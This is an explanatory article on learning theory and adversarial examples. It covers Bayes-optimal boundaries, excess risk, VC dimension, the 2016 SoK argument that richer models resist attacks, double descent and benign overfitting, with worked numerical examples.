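# Model complexity, training data and the gap between learned and ideal decision boundaries

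## What are a classifier's decision boundary and its ideal boundary?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs of road signs into "stop" and "yield". A computer stores each input as a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, so every input is a point in a space of d dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions with one label each, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted label changes. This boundary is a line or curve when d is 2, and a surface in a space of thousands of dimensions when the inputs are photographs.

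To make such a rule, engineers usually pick a family of candidate rules with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and let a computer set the parameters so that the rule makes few errors on labelled examples. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out that the learned boundary only approximates the true one, because the examples are few, the family is limited and the computer sets the parameters imperfectly. An attacker can look for inputs that lie in the gap between the two boundaries. According to a 2016 argument based on a "no free lunch" theorem, richer models can close the gap but need more data to do so.

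### The best possible rule

To measure how far a boundary is from the best one, there has to be a best one, and the labels themselves may be uncertain. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use the example of rating coffee: a colleague may taste the same brand and give it a different score, so the input does not settle the label. The usual model therefore treats an input X and its label Y as a random pair from some unknown distribution. With two labels, 0 and 1, a single function describes the uncertainty:

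η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability that an input x carries the label 1.

The ordinary error of a rule f, R(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y), is the probability that it mislabels a random input. At any input x, a rule that predicts 1 errs with probability 1 − η(x), and a rule that predicts 0 errs with probability η(x). Choosing the more probable label therefore minimizes the error at x. The Bayes classifier, f⋆, does this at every input, predicting 1 where η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 elsewhere, so no classifier has a lower ordinary error. Its error, the Bayes risk, is the average of min(η(X), 1 − η(X)), which is zero only if the input always determines the label.

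The ideal boundary is the decision boundary of the Bayes classifier. Frank (2024) notes in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that if the two classes have continuous densities, this boundary lies where the densities are equal after each is weighted by how common its class is. Inputs with η(x) = 1/2 can be assigned to either class without changing the expected error rate. In practice nobody knows η, so the ideal boundary serves as a reference for theory and for artificial examples where the experimenter chose the distribution.

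The excess risk of a rule f is its ordinary error minus the Bayes risk. Suppose f disagrees with the Bayes classifier at x. It then errs there with the larger of the two probabilities instead of the smaller, and the difference between them is |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over all inputs gives an identity that Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, take as their starting point:

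R(f) − R(f⋆) = E( |2η(X) − 1| · 1{f(X) ≠ f⋆(X)} ).

The last factor equals 1 where the two rules disagree and 0 where they agree. Each disagreement is therefore weighted, and the weight falls to zero at the ideal boundary. A reasonably good learned rule will disagree with the ideal rule mostly near that boundary.

### Two overlapping classes

In a simple example, two equally common classes share one measurement x, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0. The probability of class 1 given x is then η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which equals 1/2 at x = 0, so the ideal rule predicts class 1 above 0 and class 0 below. This rule errs on 15.9% of inputs, the share of each class's distribution that falls on the wrong side of 0, and no amount of data would lower that rate.

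If training returns a threshold of 0.3, the learned rule errs on 16.9% of inputs, one percentage point more than the ideal rule. A learner that puts the threshold halfway between the two sample averages will typically miss the ideal threshold by about this much if it has six examples of each class. An engineer who compared the two rules on a modest test set might not notice the difference in error, yet the rules disagree on every input between 0 and 0.3, which is 7.3% of all inputs.

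Out of 1,000 inputs, about 73 land in that strip. About 42 of these belong to class 1, and the learned rule gets them wrong. The other 31 belong to class 0, and the ideal rule gets them wrong. The learned rule therefore makes only about 11 more errors than the ideal rule, so the difference in their error rates understates how often they disagree.

Excess error understates the disagreement between the learned and ideal rules more as the learned rule improves. With a threshold of 0.03, the rules still disagree on 0.7% of inputs, but the excess error is only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Near the ideal boundary, the number of disagreements shrinks in proportion to the offset, while the excess error shrinks with the square of the offset.

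All of this depends on labels being noisy near the boundary. If the input always determines the label, η is 0 or 1 everywhere, every disagreement has weight 1, and the excess error equals the share of inputs on which the learned and ideal rules disagree. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that many modern tasks are close to this case. In their example, a detailed enough medical scan, together with the patient's history, may determine whether an abnormality is present. When the input does determine the label, a rule with 1% error differs from the ideal one on 1% of inputs. To cause errors on more than that 1%, an attacker has to alter inputs rather than look for ones the rule already gets wrong.

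### Where the excess error comes from

The three reasons that Goodfellow and his co-authors gave for an imperfect boundary each have a counterpart in statistics. Call the set of rules that a learning method can choose from its hypothesis class. Let g be the rule in the class with the lowest ordinary error, ĝ the rule in the class with the fewest errors on the n training examples, and f the rule that the computer actually returns. Then

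R(f) − R(f⋆) = (R(f) − R(ĝ)) + (R(ĝ) − R(g)) + (R(g) − R(f⋆)).

The last bracket is the approximation error. If the ideal boundary is a circle and the class contains only straight lines, some approximation error remains however much data there is. The middle bracket is the estimation error, which comes from using a finite sample to choose among the rules in the class. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the standard account of how the two errors change with the size of the class. A larger class has more expressive power, meaning it can represent a wider range of boundaries, so its approximation error is smaller. But it also contains more rules that fit the sample by luck, so its estimation error tends to be larger.

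The first bracket is the optimisation error, which arises because the computer stops before it finds ĝ. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) credits this term to Bottou and Bousquet, who argued that when computing time is the limit, a rough fit to all the data can beat a precise fit to part of it. The term can be negative, because ĝ is the best rule on the training examples, and a rule that fits those slightly worse may do better on new inputs.

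In the two-normal example, the class of all thresholds contains the ideal threshold, 0, so the approximation error is zero and the extra percentage point of error comes entirely from having so few training examples.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) uses a common description, in which the approximation error is the distance from the best rule in the class to the Bayes classifier, and the estimation error is the average distance from the learned rule to the best in the class. This description is helpful as long as the reader remembers that "distance" means a difference in error rate. The thresholds 0 and 0.3 differ by one percentage point in error rate, but they classify more than 7% of inputs differently. The rate of disagreement matters to an attacker at least as much as the difference in error rate.

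### How many examples a class needs

We need a measure of a class's size before we can claim that larger classes need more data. The number of parameters, p, is an obvious measure but can be misleading. Petersen and Zech give the example of the rules that predict 1 wherever sin(wx) is at least zero. These rules have only one parameter, w, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which they can match any labels, because a large enough w makes the boundary oscillate as fast as needed.

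The VC dimension, v, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this. It is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For example, each rule in one class uses a straight line in the plane, predicting 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Three points that do not lie on one line can be labeled in eight ways, and for each of these some line separates the 1s from the 0s. No set of four points can be labeled in every possible way. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can separate it from them. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. So v = 3 for lines in the plane. For flat boundaries in d dimensions v = d + 1, and for the sine rules it is infinite.

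Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error with a given confidence. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, works in the setting known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which some member of the class labels every example without a mistake. The learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with error at most ε, and it must manage this for every distribution of inputs and every possible member of the class. The number of examples needed is then of order

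(v + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where "of order" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on the class.

The lower bound in this result dates from 1989, when two groups proved bounds of this form. One of them is (v − 1)/(32ε), so a class with v = 1,001 needs at least 3,125 examples for an error of 1%. The known upper bound held for any method that fits its training examples perfectly, but its v term had an extra factor of log(1/ε). Hanneke removed this factor with a method that trains many classifiers on heavily overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote.

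The formula describes the worst case. Its lower bound means that some distribution of inputs is that hard to learn from, but a real task may be far easier. The formula also assumes that the class contains a perfect classifier. Without that assumption, a learner can only be expected to come within ε of the error of the best rule in the class, and the number of examples grows like v/ε² instead of v/ε, as Ben-David and colleagues recount. At ε = 1%, that is a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants. A class that contains the Bayes classifier does not, in general, avoid the v/ε² growth. The thresholds in the two-normal example include the Bayes classifier, but even that errs on 15.9% of inputs, so the v/ε formula does not apply.

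### Inputs that an attacker has changed

Everything so far concerns naturally occurring inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within an allowed set of changes, to make the classifier get it wrong. Adversarial examples became widely known in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues made a neural network mislabel photographs by changing them too slightly for a person to see. Goodfellow and colleagues credit them with being the first to demonstrate this on a computer-vision model.

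The attack radius, r, is the largest change that the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The Euclidean norm adds up the squared changes to all d numbers and takes the root; the maximum norm looks only at the number that changed most. Frank, for example, cites results for small colour photographs at a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to eight of its 255 steps. The robust error of a rule f is the probability that some allowed change to a random input makes it wrong:

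Rᵣ(f) = P( f(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r ).

At r = 0 this is the ordinary error. It never decreases as r grows, because a larger r gives the attacker more options. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) use the same quantity in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

In the two-normal example, a radius of 0.3 lets the attacker push any measurement 0.3 towards the wrong side. The ideal threshold then misclassifies every class 1 input below 0.3 and every class 0 input above −0.3, and its error rises from 15.9% to 24.2%. The error of the learned threshold, 0.3, rises from 16.9% to 25.2%. At a radius of 1, the ideal rule is wrong half the time. Theorists call a rule with the lowest robust error an adversarial Bayes classifier, which can differ from the Bayes classifier.

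The formula keeps the label fixed while the input moves. That seems right for a photograph of a panda, since a few faint specks do not change which animal it shows. It is more debatable when an attacker shifts a measurement from 0.1 to −0.1, because class 0 is the better guess at −0.1, yet the formula counts the ideal rule's choice of class 0 as an error. Petersen and Zech use a stricter definition. They posit a "ground truth" classifier that stands for human judgement, and they count x′ as an adversarial example only if the ground truth gives x and x′ the same label and the trained classifier is right on x and wrong on x′. If the threshold 0 is the ground truth, it has no adversarial examples at any radius under this definition, although its robust error at r = 0.3 is 24.2%.

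Their ground truth also differs from the Bayes classifier on inputs that do not occur naturally. A camera would not produce a photograph of a panda with carefully chosen noise added, so such an image may lie where the distribution of natural inputs has zero probability. A person still sees a panda, but η is undefined there, and a Bayes classifier may predict anything without increasing its ordinary error. A rule can therefore match the ideal one on every natural input and still be wrong on inputs that an attacker builds.

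## What is the original argument linking complexity, data and attacks?

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) set out the argument in a short theoretical section at the end of *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on machine learning. They argue that attackers exploit whatever a simple hypothesis class cannot represent, so a richer class would help.

The original argument starts from a perfect classifier, one that predicts the right class for every possible input. Nobody can manipulate such a classifier, because it makes no errors. Adversarial examples therefore show that a classifier is inaccurate, and by this argument the supposed choice between robustness and better prediction is false.

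The words "every possible input" matter because a rule can match the ideal one on every natural input and still be wrong elsewhere. In a later talk, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) described an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the records of someone who is merely nearsighted, the model must still pick one of these answers, and Papernot counts that as an error even if the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. So the premise links robustness to accuracy on all inputs, a much stronger requirement than accuracy on natural ones. The premise also assumes that each input has one right label, which is not the case for the overlapping classes in the two-normal example.

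### Where a straight boundary fails

A few months earlier, McDaniel, Papernot and Celik (2016) had illustrated the problem in *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* with a curved true boundary and a straight learned one on a plane. They called the areas between the two "adversarial regions" and attributed them to incomplete training data. They pointed out that the straight line classified every training sample correctly and that nobody could do better without more samples or information. But more samples would not remove the line's approximation error, and *SoK* centres its argument on this limit of the model class.

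Its figure has four panels. The first shows points from two classes and the true boundary between them, which bends sharply in the top left corner, where there are few points. The second adds the straight line that a linear classifier learns from this data. In the third, crosses mark the points that the line gets wrong, and an oval in the top left corner marks the region from which an attacker draws inputs uniformly at random. The line makes many errors inside the oval, as any straight line would, because the true boundary there is too crooked. The last panel replaces the line with a curve that follows the true boundary more closely and makes fewer errors, both overall and inside the oval, as long as it does not overfit.

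The linear classifier's mistakes in the corner barely raise its ordinary error rate, because few natural inputs fall there. An attacker can make these mistakes frequent by sending inputs only from the corner.

### How to measure an attack

Papernot and colleagues describe an attack as a change of distribution. Natural inputs and their labels come from a distribution D, and the attacker replaces it with another, D′. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) takes the same view and treats a model's robust accuracy on one distribution as its ordinary accuracy on another.

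The definitions work for any measure of loss, but error rates are the easiest case. Let L be the lowest error that any rule in the simple class H achieves on D, and let L′ be the lowest that any rule in H achieves on D′. The attack is *α-effective* against H and D if

L′ = L + α.

For example, suppose D′ puts equal probability on the four corners of a small square, and adjacent corners have different labels. A line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, so L′ is 25%. If the best line for natural inputs misclassifies 5% of them, this attack has α = 0.20.

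The rule that achieves L′ need not be the rule the defender has deployed. In effect, α measures the harm that remains after the defender has retrained on unlimited data from the attacker's distribution. The authors also consider a more natural definition, how much worse the deployed rule does on D′, but set it aside because better data can often repair the damage. In an example in their appendix, each rule in the class uses one or two straight lines. One such rule comes very close to the true boundary, but the learner picks a poor one from the training data. It would find a good rule if it trained on data from a different distribution, or if the adversarial examples were added to the training set. When α is positive, no extra data can bring the error on D′ down to L, because even the best rule in the class does worse than that.

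### The two theorems

A defender rarely knows whether an attacker is present, so Papernot and colleagues assume there is one with probability q. The expected loss of a rule is then (1 − q) times its error on D plus q times its error on D′.

By Theorem 1, if the attack is α-effective against H, every rule in H has an expected loss of at least L + qα. This follows because each rule's error is at least L on D and at least L + α on D′, so the weighted sum is at least (1 − q)L + q(L + α). Choosing at random among several rules in H does not help, since an average of losses cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

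The result follows directly from the definition, so its importance depends on whether effective attacks exist. The authors leave open when such attacks exist and what resources they would require. They offer the figure as a reason to think that the attacks are common. The bound can also be optimistic for the defender, who has to use one rule for both distributions, because a line that does well in the crooked corner may do badly elsewhere.

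Theorem 2 is about a richer class H′ that contains H. Roughly, H′ is *β-rich* if its best rule beats the best rule in H by at least β on every distribution. If H′ is β-rich and an attack is α-effective against H, some rule in H′ has an expected loss of at most L + qα − β against that attack.

Suppose that L = 0.05, q = 0.2, α = 0.3 and β = 0.04. The bounds are then:

| Class | Error on natural inputs | Error on attacker's inputs | Expected loss |
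|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | at least 0.05 | at least 0.35 | at least 0.11 |
| Richer | at most 0.01 | at most 0.31 | at most 0.07 |

The guarantee for the richer class still allows errors on almost a third of the attacker's inputs. The theorem cannot guarantee much better than this, because the gain β must also apply to natural inputs, where an error of 5% cannot fall by more than 5 percentage points. The guaranteed bound on the loss never drops below qα, here 0.06, whatever the richer class. If the simple class errs on only 1% of natural inputs, the guaranteed improvement is at most one percentage point, however damaging the attack. A richer class may do far better than that on the attacker's inputs, as the curve in the figure does, but Theorem 2 does not guarantee it.

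### Where data enters

Neither theorem includes the number of training examples, n. Both compare the best rules in the classes, and the authors assume the learner has enough data to find those rules almost exactly. They call this assumption practical in many applications.

The caveat that a richer class may overfit when there is too little data comes later, in a paragraph headed "Complexity is not free". It concerns estimation error, whereas the theorems concern the error of the best rule in each class. Suppose the best rules have losses of 0.11 in the simple class and 0.07 in the richer class, and that, with the data available, the learned rules are worse than these by 0.01 and 0.06. The learned rules then have losses of 0.12 and 0.13, so the defender would have done better to keep the simple class.

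The whole trade-off depends on this caveat, which Papernot and colleagues take from general learning theory without proving anything new about it. Since most practitioners have a dataset of fixed size, Papernot and colleagues advise looking for the best level of complexity by experiment. Later work on "double descent" found that test error can rise and then fall again as models grow, so the search may not have a simple answer. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) revisited the result in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* They likewise attributed the tension to limited data, and also to the lack of suitable learning algorithms.

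*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) separates three explanations that the 2016 section combines. Robust classifiers may be hard to obtain because learning one takes more examples, because it takes more computation, or because every accurate and robust classifier for the task is complicated. The third explanation, which Theorems 1 and 2 address, would hold even for a learner with unlimited data and computing time.

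The phrase "no free lunch" can also mislead. Under the classical theorem of that name, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, no learning algorithm does better than any other on new inputs, averaged over all possible datasets. Goodfellow and Papernot explain that this theorem applies only if one assumes nothing about the structure of the problem, whereas research on adversarial examples assumes that small changes do not alter the correct label. The 2016 paper instead compares its result to one about the tension between the usefulness of data and its privacy. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, which Goodfellow wrote with two of the 2016 authors, still listed an adversarial version of the classical theorem as an open question in 2018.

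### How rich is a β-rich class?

No class can satisfy the definition of β-richness as printed in 2016. The definition requires that, on every distribution, the best rule in H′ has a loss no greater than the *minimum* of l and the simple class's lowest loss minus β, where l is the lowest loss that any rule could achieve on that distribution. On some distributions the simple class's lowest loss is zero, so H′ would need a loss of −β, which is impossible.

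Reading "minimum" as "maximum" repairs the definition. The richer class must then either improve by β or do as well as any rule could. This is probably the intended meaning. Theorem 2 assumes that l is far below the simple class's loss minus β on both D and D′, which makes the maximum exactly the value used in the proof.

Even so, requiring this for "every distribution" is a very strong condition. Take β = 0.04, and pick an input on which two of the simple rules disagree. One of the two rules is right on that input, whatever its label. Now put 96% of the probability on this input, spread the other 4% over any finite collection of other inputs, and label the collection in any way. The rule that is right on the common input errs at most 4% of the time. The richer class must improve on this by 0.04 or match the best possible rule, and either way it must contain a rule with no errors on the whole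 collection. It can therefore label arbitrarily large collections in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. By the 1989 lower bound, no number of examples then guarantees a small error. Taken literally, Theorem 2 requires a class so rich that the theorem's other assumption, ample data, cannot hold in general.

Papernot and colleagues list much more modest ways of adding complexity: more features, curved boundaries instead of flat ones, more neurons in a network, or combinations of several classifiers. For instance, replacing lines in the plane with quadratic curves raises the VC dimension from 3 to 6. To cover such cases, one could require an improvement of β only on D and D′. But the proof would then have a gap, because it treats the rule in H′ that does best on the attacker's distribution as also the best on natural inputs, and these may be different rules. The argument works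 if H′ contains a single rule that beats the simple class by β on both distributions. The curve in the figure's last panel is meant to be such a rule, so it is reasonable to assume that one exists for some tasks, but this has to be added as a separate assumption.

### Which attacks the theorems cover

The guarantee in Theorem 2 holds only against an attack aimed at the simpler class. Elsewhere in the survey, Papernot and colleagues describe a game in which the defender publishes a classifier and the attacker then decides how to alter the inputs. In Theorem 2, the attacker instead chooses D′ before the defender introduces H′. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that the defender gets no benefit from the richer class if the attack also works against that class.

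That is slightly too pessimistic. Applying Theorem 1 to the richer class, with an error of 0.01 on natural inputs, gives a loss of at least 0.01 + 0.2α, where α now measures the new attack. If α is still 0.3, this bound is 0.07, the same as before. An α of 0.45 would raise it to 0.10 and undo most of the gain. Attackers do adapt in practice. Goodfellow and Papernot report that models trained to resist fast, single-step attacks usually resist new single-step attacks, but slower, multi-step attacks usually fool them.

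An attack can also succeed in a way that more complex classifiers would not fix. In the two-normal example, an attacker with radius 0.3 can shift both classes 0.3 towards each other. The best threshold is still 0, but its error rises by 8.3 percentage points, so α = 0.083. No classifier does better on the shifted inputs, because the shift makes the labels harder to predict. Theorem 2 excludes this case by assuming that the lowest possible loss on D′ is small.

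Neither theorem limits how far an input may move. The attacker in the figure supplies inputs from a different part of the plane instead of moving natural inputs by at most r, and these could even be unaltered natural inputs of a rare kind. The same formulas would describe a change that involves no attacker, such as a new camera, which *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* mentions as a common cause of lower accuracy. The theorems are therefore about changes of distribution in general, and they do not explain why a change too faint for a person to notice can fool a classifier.

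When Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published the revised conference version of *SoK* in 2018, they left out the whole section containing the theorems, including its definitions and proofs. They kept only a remark that, paradoxically, the complexity of learned models makes them hard to defend, yet a model needs that complexity to be robust. They added that this may put the defender at a fundamental disadvantage.

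### Features that an ideal judge would ignore

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the features a classifier uses. They compared the classifier with an "oracle", a process that produces the true labels. For photographs, the oracle is a group of people. For PDF files that may contain malware, it can be an isolated computer that opens each file and monitors what happens.

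In their model, both the classifier and the oracle first extract features from an input and then apply a simple decision rule to them. Each has its own measure of distance, based on its features. They define adversarial examples much as Petersen and Zech do, with the oracle as the ground truth, but use the oracle's measure to decide whether two inputs are close. Their main theorem concerns classifiers that give the same label to inputs that are close by the classifier's own measure. They state that such a classifier is robust if and only if any two inputs that are close by the oracle's measure are also close by the classifier's.

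Wang and colleagues conclude that a single unnecessary feature is enough to ruin robustness, however accurate the classifier is on natural inputs. An attacker can change that feature by any amount without the oracle detecting a difference. This holds only if the feature affects the decision, so an extra feature with zero weight does no harm. If the classifier has exactly the oracle's features, it is robust and can be accurate. If it lacks some of them and has no extra ones, it is robust but inaccurate, like a rule that gives every input the same label.

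This conflicts with the advice in *SoK*, which lists "considering more features" first among the ways to enrich a class. Wang and colleagues single out the belief that extra features always help as a mistake in security applications.

Suppose the oracle labels an input 1 when its first measurement, x₁, is positive, and that a second measurement, x₂, equals x₁ in every natural input. A classifier that predicts 1 when x₁ + x₂ is positive makes no errors on natural inputs. An attacker can change the input (1, 1) by lowering x₂ to −2. The sum is now −1, so the classifier predicts 0, but the oracle's label is still 1 because it depends only on x₁.

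This attack has α = 0 by the 2016 definition. The rule "predict 1 when x₁ is positive" also has a straight boundary and makes no errors on either distribution, so the simple class is rich enough. Yet the attacker can make the deployed classifier wrong on every input. Neither a richer class nor more natural data would help the defender, because nothing in natural inputs distinguishes x₁ from x₂. The defender needs examples in which the two measurements differ, such as the attacker's inputs with the oracle's labels.

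## Does a more complex model need more data?

The 2016 argument relied on a premise from general learning theory that a richer hypothesis class overfits more easily and so needs more data. This premise concerns ordinary accuracy, without an attacker. Experiments since about 2018 have shown that large neural networks are often exceptions to it, although textbooks had treated it as settled.

### The classical trade-off

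*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) describes the textbook account, in which test error follows a U-shaped curve as the model class grows, because approximation error falls while estimation error rises. The class size at which test error is lowest depends on the number of training examples, n.

Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from a unit square, the ideal boundary is the square's diagonal, and a random 20% of labels are wrong. A learner divides the square into a grid of k × k cells and predicts the most common training label in each cell. This model class can label one point per cell in every possible way, so v = k². For simplicity, assume every cell receives the same number of training examples.

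The diagonal crosses k cells, and whichever label the learner picks for each, it disagrees with the ideal rule on half of that cell. The two therefore disagree on at least 1/(2k) of the square. Disagreement raises the probability of error by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the approximation error is 0.3/k. The estimation error comes from the other cells, where wrong labels sometimes outnumber right ones. This happens in 20% of cells with one example each and 2% of cells with nine.

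| Cells (v) | Approximation error | Total excess error, n = 900 | Total excess error, n = 8,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 900 | 1.0% | 12.6% | 2.1% |

The finest grid is the worst of the three with 900 examples and the best with 8,100, as the 2016 premise predicts. The amount of data needed also depends on the number of measurements per example. Halving the cell width halves the approximation error, but it takes four times as many cells in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten, and each cell needs its own examples.

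With 900 cells and 900 examples, the learner fits every training label, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation. Interpolation looked like a mistake because of results such as those for the nearest-neighbour rule, which also interpolates because it copies the label of the closest training example. Ranade and Sahai (2026) recall in *The Fourth Quadrant* that this rule's error approaches roughly twice the Bayes risk as data accumulate. With more data, its error in the square would approach 32%, compared with 20% for the ideal rule.

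### Error that falls a second time

Large neural networks routinely fit their training data exactly and still predict well. To see how this fits with the U-shaped curve, Belkin and colleagues kept enlarging their models after the training error had reached zero. One model was a sum of p waves with random frequencies, in which only the coefficients of the waves were trained. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. When several sets of coefficients fitted the data equally well, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squares.

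For small p, the test error followed the usual U-shaped curve. It then rose to a peak at p = n = 10,000, where the model could only just fit the data and was useless as a classifier. Past the peak, the error fell below the lowest point of the U. The limiting case of infinitely many waves did best. Belkin and colleagues named this shape "double descent" and also found it with photographs, speech and text. In a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits, the peak came at about 40,000 parameters because the network had to fit ten outputs for each image.

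Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. For random forests, which average many decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree until it could interpolate, then added more trees. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) re-examines their experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression, and finds that in each one a second aspect of the model or its training changes exactly at the interpolation threshold. By that account, the second descent comes from enlarging the model in a different way, and the plot joins two separate curves end to end. The critique does not cover the neural network experiments. In those, Belkin and colleagues started each small network from the weights of a still smaller one and each large network from random weights, but the curve kept its shape when they used random weights throughout.

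In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) varied the width of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and trained each version for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When 10% or 20% of the training labels were replaced with wrong ones, the test error peaked near the width at which the network could just fit its training data. With the original labels, the test error only levelled off near that width. Even without added label errors, a peak appeared on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and in the robust error of adversarially trained networks.

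More data moved the peak in test error towards larger models. Some translation models near the peak did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000, because they could only just fit the larger dataset. For a range of mid-sized image networks, four times as much data made no difference. More data did help models well away from the peak, on either side. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw extra data do harm when they stopped training at the best moment, and stopping early usually removed the double descent as well.

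For ordinary accuracy, then, a more complex model needs more data only up to the peak in test error. With a fixed dataset, an engineer whose network barely fits the data can often improve it by making it larger, whereas the U-shaped curve implies that a smaller network would do better.

### Why counting parameters misleads

Every model past the peak fits the training data perfectly, so training error cannot explain why the larger ones do better. Belkin and colleagues' explanation is that the method picks, from the rules that fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. A class with more waves still contains all the old solutions, with the new coefficients set to zero, so this smallest sum can only stay the same or fall. Small coefficients tend to give smooth functions, which suit many real tasks.

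They illustrate this with ten data points and a model built from randomly placed bends instead of waves. With 40 bends, the fitted curve swings widely between the points, and the size of its coefficients, adjusted for their number, is about 695. With 4,000 bends, the adjusted size falls to about 159 and the curve is visibly smoother. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post by a co-author of the paper of that name, gives a similar example in which gradient descent fits a polynomial of degree 1,000. The curve passes through every training point but stays close to the true function.

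The VC dimension does no better than the parameter count at predicting where the peak will be. Wrong labels are harder to fit, so adding them moves the peak towards larger models, but the VC dimension doesn't change because it depends only on the model class. Nakkiran and colleagues instead proposed "effective model complexity", which is the largest n at which a given training procedure still gets close to zero training error. This measure depends on the labels, the length of training and any random alterations of the training images. It also explains why the test error of a large network can fall, rise and fall again during a single training run, since longer training lets the same network fit more examples. However, an engineer has to train the network to find the measure's value, and Nakkiran and colleagues have no principled way to decide how close to zero the training error must be.

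All of this is consistent with the 1989 lower bound, which applies only to the hardest distribution for a class. Real photographs are evidently not that distribution, and training does not pick at random among the rules that fit. Belkin and colleagues also point out that not every large network is past its peak. They estimate that fitting ImageNet's million images and thousand classes exactly could take about a billion parameters, more than many networks of the time had.

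### Do two training runs find the same boundary?

Two networks with the same test accuracy may have quite different boundaries, because test accuracy is measured on natural inputs. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared networks' boundaries in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* They took three CIFAR-10 training images at a time and recorded the label each network gave to 2,500 points on the plane that passes through them in the space of all possible images. Most of these points are blends of the three images. The reproducibility score of two networks is the share of points on which they agree, averaged over 500 planes.

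Two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights each classified about 95.3% of test images correctly. They could therefore disagree on at most about 9.4% of those images, since at least one network must be wrong wherever they differ. On planes of blended images, they disagreed on 16.3% of points. Test accuracy is therefore a weaker guide to the boundary among blended images, which an attacker is free to submit. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, and wider networks of this kind agreed more often.

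The same team then varied the width of ResNet-18 with 20% of the training labels wrong. They set the number of filters in proportion to k, which is 64 in the standard network.

| Width k | Test error | Boundary on the planes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | bottom of the U | few regions, similar from run to run |
| 10 | peak | many fragments, different from run to run |
| 64 | low again | few regions, similar from run to run |

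The instability at k = 10 matches the usual explanation of the peak. A network that can barely fit its data has very few ways to do so, and small random differences in training determine where its boundary falls.

These results don't show that the wide networks have found the ideal boundary. Each architecture reproduces its own boundary fairly well, but the boundaries differ between architectures, so most of them must be wrong somewhere. The wide networks were also fitted to the same wrong labels in every run. Somepalli and colleagues measured the distance from training images to the edge of their region in random directions. Beyond k = 10, this distance grew for mislabelled images as well, so the regions where the network had learned a wrong label were growing while its test error fell. They conclude that the second descent happens because needless fragments disappear, and that the errors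 around mislabelled images remain.

### What wrong labels leave behind

Fitting wrong labels without losing test accuracy is called "benign overfitting". Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues questioned the name in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020). A rule could match the ideal one everywhere except at the mislabelled training points, where it gives the wrong label. Such a rule interpolates the training data, and its ordinary error is the lowest possible because a new input almost never lands exactly on one of those points.

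But an attacker can reach them. In the square from earlier, about 180 of 900 examples are mislabeled, and about 20% of all inputs lie within 0.02 of a mislabeled example. With 8,100 examples, about 1,620 are mislabeled and the share of inputs rises to 86%, although the ordinary error stays the same.

Sanyal and colleagues turned this into a theorem about every classifier that interpolates. Suppose that m balls, each of radius r/2, together contain at least a share c₁ of the inputs. Each ball contains at least a share c₂/m, and all the inputs within a ball have the same true label. Someone flips each training label with probability φ. If

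n ≥ (m / (φc₂)) · log(m/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all n labels has a robust error of at least c₁ at attack radius r, measured against the true labels.

The proof bounds the chance that some ball contains no mislabelled training example. Each example is mislabelled and lies in a given ball with probability at least φc₂/m, so the chance that no such example appears among the n is at most e^(−nφc₂/m). The condition on n makes this at most δ/m, and summing over the m balls gives at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a point that the classifier gets wrong, and any input in the ball can reach that point by moving at most r. If 100 equal balls hold all the data and 1% of labels are wrong, about 76,000 examples are enough, at δ = 5%, to make every input vulnerable. Using a richer class does not prevent this, because the theorem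 covers any classifier.

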